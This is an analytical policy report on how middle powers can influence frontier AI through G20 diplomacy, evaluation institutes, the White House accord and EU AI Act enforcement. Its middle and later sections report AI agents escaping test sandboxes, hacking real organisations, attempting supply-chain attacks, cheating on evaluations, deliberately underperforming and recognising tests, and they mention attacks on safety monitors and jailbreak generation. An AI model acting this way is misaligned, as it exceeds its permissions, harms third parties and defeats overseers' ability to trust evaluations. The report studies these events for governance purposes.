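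A member would gain by leaving even if Washington's offer were worth nothing, because the licence delays harm it more than guaranteed access helps it. Real governments also care about their reputations and their relations with one another, which may keep them in a coalition for longer than these figures suggest. But a real great power can threaten to withdraw military protection as well as delay licences.

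### Arrangements that change the result

A coalition can discourage members from leaving by giving them benefits that outsiders cannot get. Suppose the five countries also run shared data centres and buy from one another's companies, and that this is worth $3 billion a year to each. The next table shows how this and other arrangements would affect a member's decision to stay or leave if the other four stayed.

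| Hypothetical arrangement | Value of staying | Value of leaving, without a separate deal | Separate deal needed to tempt a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | $7 billion | None |
| Shared projects for members only | $9 billion | $7 billion | More than $2 billion |
| Penalty of $3 billion for leaving | $6 billion | $4 billion | More than $2 billion |
| Coalition fails if any member leaves | $6 billion | $0 | More than $6 billion |
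| Shared projects, and coalition fails if any member leaves | $9 billion | $0 | More than $9 billion |

Shared projects and penalties have the same effect in these figures, but penalties are harder to enforce. A country that leaves a shared data centre automatically loses its place there. Brookings recommends this kind of rule, called "contribution-for-access". Countries and companies that supply money, energy, data or purchases would receive matching rights to the shared facilities for as long as they kept contributing. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, as long as they did not divert the shared assets.

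Making every member indispensable has the largest effect, since a country that leaves can then no longer free-ride on the others' efforts to make models safer. This favours small groups whose members bring different strengths. If the Netherlands contributed lithography machines, Japan photoresist and South Korea memory, none could assume that the others would succeed without it. But Washington would then need to win over only one of them to defeat the effort, and any member could demand extra favours in return for staying. Brookings wants a supermajority to decide on major spending so that no single member can hold out for such favours. A coalition cannot fully protect itself against both free-riding and holdouts.

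None of these arrangements helps a country whose partners have all left. A treaty can reduce that risk by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. Until then, each government could sign without confronting Washington, and could still take the separate deal if too few others joined. But Washington might start applying pressure before the treaty took effect, so governments would benefit from ratifying at about the same time.

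A group can also take away its members' power to make separate deals. EU countries have done this for tariffs, which the Commission negotiates for all of them. They have not done it for export controls, so the Dutch government had to deal with Washington over ASML largely alone. If EU governments gave the Commission that power, the United States would have to negotiate with the EU as a whole, but the Netherlands would lose control over its most valuable company's exports. Verfassungsblog's complaint about Pax Silica also applies here, because a bloc that negotiates as one needs a public way to decide what it wants.

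Airbus and Gaia-X show how much joint projects depend on binding commitments. Airbus, which several European governments backed to compete with American aircraft makers, had a company responsible for delivery, its own balance sheet, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data services, had an association that wrote standards, little capital, and no product for which anyone was responsible. Its members could drift away and lose little, while an Airbus partner that pulled out would have lost work and orders. Brookings uses this contrast to argue for binding purchases. But Airbus may make a coalition to demand access to American AI look easier than it is, because building aircraft did not require European governments to confront the United States as directly.

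### The British G20 presidency

The G20 includes both countries where the leading AI developers are based, along with 17 others, the EU and the African Union. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports.

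He gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
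- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Some of these commitments would be much easier to check than others. An outsider can find out whether a company reported an incident or let independent experts in, but nobody can yet certify that a highly capable system will always remain under control. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A compact that promised control without specifying reports and inspections would be easy to sign, but it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it.

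The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered to have the institute evaluate their models. Companies can decline these requests. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that the government would give full details of its G20 priorities after Miami (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

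Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. This is difficult. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration despite its objections. Britain could get a compact through in the same way, but without the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers. Leaving out China would exempt the makers of the strongest open-weight models.

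The G20 offers some reason for hope. Turobov (2025) studied 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those on AI governance never used the language of race or rivalry. He concludes that the G20 has quietly built up cooperation on AI. But the finding could also mean that governments kept their real disputes out of the documents, and rules on testing frontier models would raise those disputes. The United States and China could probably accept incident reporting more easily than foreign inspections, since a company can report an incident without giving another country access to its models.

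Britain also has a timing problem. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's first months in office suggest his timetable could shift dramatically. The government plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Waiting may keep developers cooperative and avoid rules that clash with an eventual compact. But if the summit fails, Britain will have spent a year without a law and will have asked other governments to accept checks it had not made compulsory itself.

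A text drafted for Manchester could be useful even if the leaders did not adopt it there. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, argues that a crisis could make rapid international agreement possible if governments have prepared, and recommends writing treaty frameworks and agreeing on unacceptable risks in advance. Preparing such texts requires much less from Washington and Beijing than signing them. But waiting for a crisis leaves everyone exposed until one happens, and a frightened government might then prefer emergency controls of its own, as the United States did in June.

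### Whether any grouping has changed developers' safety practice

Pax Silica is not known to have changed how any company tests its models, and the Chinese-led organisation is only a few months old. The best evidence that a group of governments can influence AI developers comes from the AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with both the United States and China attending.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would explain what level of risk the companies considered intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that February, and xAI published a draft.

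The timing suggests that the summit prompted these four companies to act, or at least to act sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks in 2023, so the summit cannot explain those. It therefore seems to have spread the practice from the most cautious developers to others. Two middle powers appear to have achieved this by hosting a meeting, without threatening to withhold anything.

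The G7 is a weaker example. Japan used its 2023 presidency to obtain a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since April 2025, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published reports on how they follow it, though much of what they report was already company policy.

Publishing a framework is a limited change in practice. The companies wrote their own frameworks, chose their own limits and judged their own compliance, and no government could penalise a company that fell short. The Manchester Compact would go further if it gave outside experts the right to check those judgments. Few governments have people who could do the checking, and Britain can offer to do so mainly because of its AI Security Institute.

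## Evaluation institutes as a source of influence

In November 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test advanced AI models, although no law gave it a right to access them. Much of Google DeepMind works in London, but its owner is American. AISI now has agreements to work with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes it as respected in both Washington and Brussels.

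Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them worked for the companies that build the models. AISI recruited some from American developers for a "tour of duty" in government, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton, 2026). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. It could also draw on Britain's security agencies, which know more than most companies about real cyberattacks.

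This skill gave developers a reason to hand over their models. Developers get specialist testing, and an outside result persuades customers and governments more than a company's own. AISI can also compare models from rival companies. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the institute has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare each new model with earlier ones.

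Testers have to keep finding weaknesses to stay useful. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique works against the best-defended systems. In July, AISI described its attacks on the internal monitors that companies use to catch their own models misbehaving. Developers can use such findings to fix a weak monitor before a model or a criminal exploits it.

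Other countries then copied the methods. AISI made this easy by releasing Inspect, its software for testing language models, to the public in April 2024. An institute or company that adopts Inspect runs its tests in a form that British engineers designed, so Britain gains some say over what counts as a good test without negotiating a treaty.

The Dutch position in lithography depends on a machine nobody else can make, while Britain gives away much of what AISI produces. A developer that stopped cooperating with AISI would lose expert help and some credibility, a small loss compared with losing its supply of chips. AISI therefore has little leverage in the sense used for chokepoints, but Washington also has little reason to retaliate against a government that is offering help.

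### One evaluation from access to publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. AISI had early access, which depended on Anthropic's consent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not state how long the testers had or how closely they could inspect the model. Such access is usually short. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer, whose testers included AISI, gave an outside evaluator at most three weeks of continuous access before a release.

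In the simpler of the institute's two kinds of hacking test, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These tests cover single skills, while a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across many machines.

AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that AISI had built. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged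 16.

Ten attempts give only a rough measure, since three successes fit any true success rate from about 11% to 60%. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which fits a true rate from about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap so much that this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

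The simulated networks behind AISI's April result had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems after gaining access to their network. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

The public saw a summary and advice on basic defences, such as installing security updates and keeping logs. Developers usually see more, and see it sooner. When AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, OpenAI received the findings before releasing it.

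The institute could not have delayed a release of Mythos Preview, since it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. It can only give a developer or a minister a reason to act. Anthropic had already restricted the model, so the test probably did more to draw other governments towards Britain than to change the company's behaviour.

### How other institutes compare

The staff and budget figures here come from government announcements and press reports from 2022 to 2025, and some of these bodies have probably grown since.

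| Institute | Staff and money | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None | Early access by agreement with several leading developers |
| Japan | About 30 staff, with plans for 200 | None | By agreement |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned at its launch | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law | By agreement and through joint tests |
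| Singapore | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | None | By agreement and through joint tests |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of them not testers | Can demand information, run evaluations and restrict a model | A legal right |

Canada's institute has a budget of roughly £5 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's. An institute of that size cannot test every leading model for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks, but it can specialise. Singapore and Japan have specialised in testing how models behave in languages other than English, which American developers have less reason to check thoroughly.

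The EU's AI Office has the opposite problem from the British institute. It has a legal right to examine models (see the next section), but that right does not supply people who know what to look for. The terms of access are also vague, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. They report that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and they propose a common way to describe what an evaluator has received. If every test report included such a description, readers could tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

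### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AISI, 2026). They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

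The members have run three joint tests, and their main findings are about how to test models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. Two institutes could therefore report different scores for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

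The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of the exercise. Participants tested two open-weight models with thousands of translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers both varied by language. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could miss both problems.

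The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about which model did best, because the methods were still new.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises, although most of the leading developers are American. It has stayed in the network and hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said afterwards that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and published a shared guide to the automated testing of language models, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). The guide is not binding, but a government without its own testers can cite it when asking a developer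 how it tested a model.

China does not belong to the network, so researchers need other places to work with Chinese colleagues. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China, to agree on what safety research the world needs. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the work into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies research that rivals could safely share because everyone gains from it, such as methods for verifying an agreement.

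Astralis Foundation cites the consensus as a case where a middle power has already made AI development safer. That is generous, since the document is a research agenda that commits no government or company to funding the work. But Singapore gathered people whose governments were barely discussing AI safety with each other, and the shared agenda could save time if the two great powers ever negotiate limits.

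### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer can stop sending its models to AISI at any time, and Washington might use its unpublished review framework to tell a developer to stop. Voluntary access also makes an institute cautious, because a developer it criticizes harshly could withhold its next model.

AISI has some protection against losing access because it deals with several companies, and one that withdrew while its rivals stayed would look as if it had something to hide. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's consent. In July 2026 it found that the best recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every American developer shut it out, AISI could still learn roughly what frontier models could do half a year earlier. That would help it prepare defences but would be far too late to influence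 a release.

Developers also have a fair reason to limit access, because it can lead to leaks and accidents. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) draws on 39 experts from governments, companies and civil society to match each type of access to its risks. AISI had a serious accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. One of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others install.

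The institute published an incident report, described its security changes on 1 October, and later that month analysed why the model had behaved that way. Publishing this was probably the best way to keep developers' trust, and it warned other testers. Still, a government that wants early access to dangerous models has to show that it can contain them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested can behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide what it can do. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

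These problems weaken low scores more than high ones. If a model breaks into a network and the record shows that it did so without cheating, it has that ability, whether or not it treated the network as real. A low score may only mean that the model held back or that the testers spent too little on computing. An institute's warnings are therefore more believable than its reassurances.

AISI's main defence is to read the full record of what a model did, and it has released software to help other testers do the same. It has also tried to detect hidden abilities directly. In a 2025 experiment, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was to train a model briefly on correct answers, which tended to restore its full ability but sometimes improved honest models too. Testers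 can do this only if the developer lets them retrain the model, so better detection depends on deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

### Whose priorities an institute serves

An institute that hires from developers and relies on them for access to models may come to see risks as they do. AISI's willingness to publish unfavorable findings gives some reassurance. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But outsiders cannot tell how many findings the institute shares only with the companies.

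Pressure from an institute's own government is easier to see. In 2024 AISI listed societal impacts, including manipulation and psychological harm, among its priorities. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers have still published work on social harms since then, covering persuasion, flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems admit to being AI.

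The American counterpart has moved much further towards its government. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office had also asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

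This is a problem for Britain, which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the American centre in July. If foreign governments see that centre as an arm of the White House, they may trust joint results less, especially those about Chinese models. AISI could protect itself by publishing enough of its methods for another member of the network to repeat the test.

### The auditors in the White House accord

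On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers. A company should:

- control and monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks
- have an internal team check that those controls work
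- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

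The accord also does not specify who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or the necessary qualifications, so one company could choose a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. The same firm might even help design the controls and then approve them. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

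Axios' *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) describes a race to become the accepted evaluator. The main specialists include METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can act on their own. Some White House officials and AI executives think such groups are too close to the companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but people move between the two. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is also married to a new board member of OpenAI's foundation.

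A foreign institute would avoid part of this problem because taxpayers fund it, and it could qualify because the accord does not say who can. AISI already does similar work when it tests companies' internal monitors by attacking them. But it recruits from the developers, so it would face the same complaint about closeness. An American company would also have to let a foreign government examine its internal controls while the White House is drawing its own testing centre closer. AISI would lose some freedom too, since auditors normally agree the scope of their work with the company that hires them.

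None of the six companies is likely to appoint a foreign institute, and the accord could reduce the institutes' importance if developers decide that one outside check is enough. Britain and its partners have a better chance of influencing what the auditors do. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the January deadline means they need tests and procedures quickly. In October AISI published its view of the technical practices developers most urgently need, and the network has its guide to automated testing.

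Britain could also use the Manchester Compact, its proposal for the G20, which calls for independent checks. It could offer to accept audits under the accord as those checks if the auditors publish their methods, disclose their conflicts of interest and state what they left out. This would spare the companies a second audit and give foreign governments some control over the quality of audits under the accord.

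### When a threshold becomes the target

Testing has the most influence when a result triggers a consequence, and that usually requires a number. Many safety proposals therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The 1986 side letter shows the risk of relying on a number, because Washington treated the letter's 20% "expectation" as the measure of whether Japan had complied.

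Measurements of AI capabilities can go out of date much faster than market-share figures. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend.

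Suppose governments set a threshold at four-hour tasks when the best model can manage one-hour tasks. Reaching the threshold would take two doublings, or 16 months on the first estimate and a little over nine months on the second. A treaty that took a year to ratify could come into force after models had passed the threshold.

The measurement also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task for its February estimate but allowed 100 million in its simulated attacks. A company could test with the lower limit and report that its model was below the threshold, while a government using the higher limit found the same model above it. If the agreement did not specify the limit, the side that could retaliate would decide which result counted.

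Companies may be tempted to meet even a precise number in ways that miss its purpose, as some Japanese chip buyers did. A developer could train its model to do badly on the listed tests, or release a model that scores just under the limit and let customers add tools that push it over. Officials might also feel obliged to treat a model at 3.9 hours as safe, although it is barely less capable than one at four.

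Leaving out numbers is also a problem, because a developer that promises only to manage "unacceptable risk" can always say that it has done so. A threshold is safer if reaching it triggers a closer examination and staying below it isn't treated as proof of safety. An agreement could fix the level of danger that governments want to avoid and leave the tests, token budgets and scores to a technical body that revises them every few months. The international network could be that body, which would give its nine members other than the United States a say in how the limits apply to American models. The United States would probably want a veto over the revisions.

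## Market rules for models developed abroad

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent, but every government can decide what companies may sell on its territory. A foreign carmaker must meet the crash standards of each country where it sells cars, although those countries have no say over its factories. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, likewise covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it.

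A developer can respond to such a rule in four ways.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | One strict version costs less than several | In 2018 Microsoft gave consumers worldwide the main rights in the EU's data-protection law |
| Comply locally | The change is easy to limit to one market | In 2023 OpenAI added age checks for new users in Italy after a dispute with the Italian data-protection authority |
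| Withhold the product | The market is worth less than the cost or legal risk | In 2024 Meta did not license its Llama models that handle images to users in the EU |
| Ask its own government for help | That government is willing to retaliate | In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments |

The Brussels Effect is lawyers' name for companies adopting a European rule worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether it extends to AI. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's data-protection law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, could sell the same model everywhere and write the full documentation only for Europe. The counterargument is that the EU's safety measures for the most capable models apply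 to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost more than applying the measures everywhere.

Each argument holds for some rules. A developer can easily limit a summary of its training data to one market, but the result of a test for bioweapons abilities applies to the model it sells to everyone. Safeguards fall in between, since a developer can switch on a filter only for users in some countries.

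### What the EU requires

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

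Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to:

- test them, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the models against theft and attack

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework that states which risks it will not accept. It then assesses each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release. Signatories must normally also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown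 to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The rule for near misses is much weaker. Schwab and colleagues note that a company has to tell the AI Office about one only if the company itself concludes that the event undermines its case for the model's safety.

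Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the first list included no Chinese developer. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. Signing does not prove compliance. EU law would presume that a company complied if it followed an official European standard, but none exists yet for general-purpose models.

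The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

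It used those powers within weeks. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title suggested.

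That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

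Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. If the exemption applies, the EU cannot regulate the stage at which developers discover what a new model can do. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale at the time of the incident. The Commission could also argue that it needs to know how a company contains its models during tests to judge whether the company evaluates them properly.

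The AI Office has few people to pursue such questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has hired METR to help assess loss-of-control risks. The European Commission also introduced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel may prove one of the AI Office's better sources, because so much of the system relies on what companies report about themselves.

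So far the Commission has only requested information. In an open letter in November, three European civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the means to check companies' statements about computing use and test results.

### What twenty middle powers have written into law

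Few other governments have tried anything similar. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They chose them to cover a spread of regions and languages the team could read, then checked the selection with a score for economic weight, defence, resources, diplomacy, institutions and participation in AI governance.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for documents specifically about general-purpose AI. They found 101, and AI helped them extract and code the clauses. They sorted each clause into one or more of four categories: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search turned up nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each country.

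Of the 382 clauses coded, only 85 (22%) are legally binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own, counting the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding rules come from a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany are among the ten, but EU law applies there directly.

Binding rules on AI often place no duties on the company that built the model. Britain has twelve binding clauses, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none requires anything of a model's developer. Brazil's binding clauses concern courts, elections and criminal law. Rules on testing are especially weak. Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 clauses on testing between them, but only six are binding, and most of the 136 let organisations do their own testing. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would place duties on developers, but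 none has passed.

The study covers only legal texts, so it cannot show whether companies obey them. It also excludes defence and national security. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions draw heavily on the EU's own, which makes the EU look more complete. The gap between the EU and the other jurisdictions is still too wide for the choice of definitions to explain. Outside the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample that has passed economy-wide binding duties for developers.

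### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce a model's risks over its lifetime if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a severe impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk under the EU's rules but would fall outside the Korean rule.

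Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers test their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The abstract is probably closer to the truth, because Article 30 only directs companies to try to obtain certification.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Only the financial regulator asks for such reports, through voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The law does require large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea, so officials have someone to contact.

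Japan considered a similar law and decided against it. In February 2024 a team in the ruling party proposed requiring developers of advanced models to notify the government and report to it. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* suggests that the main motive was to avoid criticism for lacking a law if advanced AI caused problems elsewhere. The AI Act that parliament passed in May 2025 dropped these duties. It created a strategy headquarters in the cabinet and described what the government and companies should do, without new regulations or penalties. CSIS attributes this partly to the Japanese public worrying less about future AI than Western publics do, and partly to companies' habit of following official guidance.

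Japan puts pressure on suppliers through government purchasing. Under a 2026 guideline, officials use check sheets to confirm that generative AI has been tested before a public body uses it, and again after a major update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the chip dispute, though, many firms ignored such guidance until sanctions were imposed, so American AI developers may not follow it unless they want government contracts.

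| | EU | South Korea | Japan | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26, plus two other conditions | No threshold | Above 10^26; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Test models, reduce risks, protect models | Assess and reduce risks | None | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Not in the AI law | Not in the AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
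| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | About $20,000 | None | $1 million per violation |

### Whether developers have changed their practice

The best evidence so far concerns what companies tell regulators. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Without the Act, a European regulator would probably have had to rely on what the company chose to publish. The European Commission says it has held discussions with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it has not described any specific change that resulted.

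It is harder to show that the Act has changed how companies build or test models. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before its duties took effect, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has required many of them to do so since January 2026. A company that updates its framework now could be responding to EU law, California law or its customers. There is no clear public case of a developer changing a model's training or cancelling a release because of Article 55.

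Critics who blame the AI Act's safety duties for Europe's late access to AI have little direct evidence. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in Europe two months later than in most other countries, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after American ones. Those delays, like Meta's decision on Llama, involved data protection or competition law.

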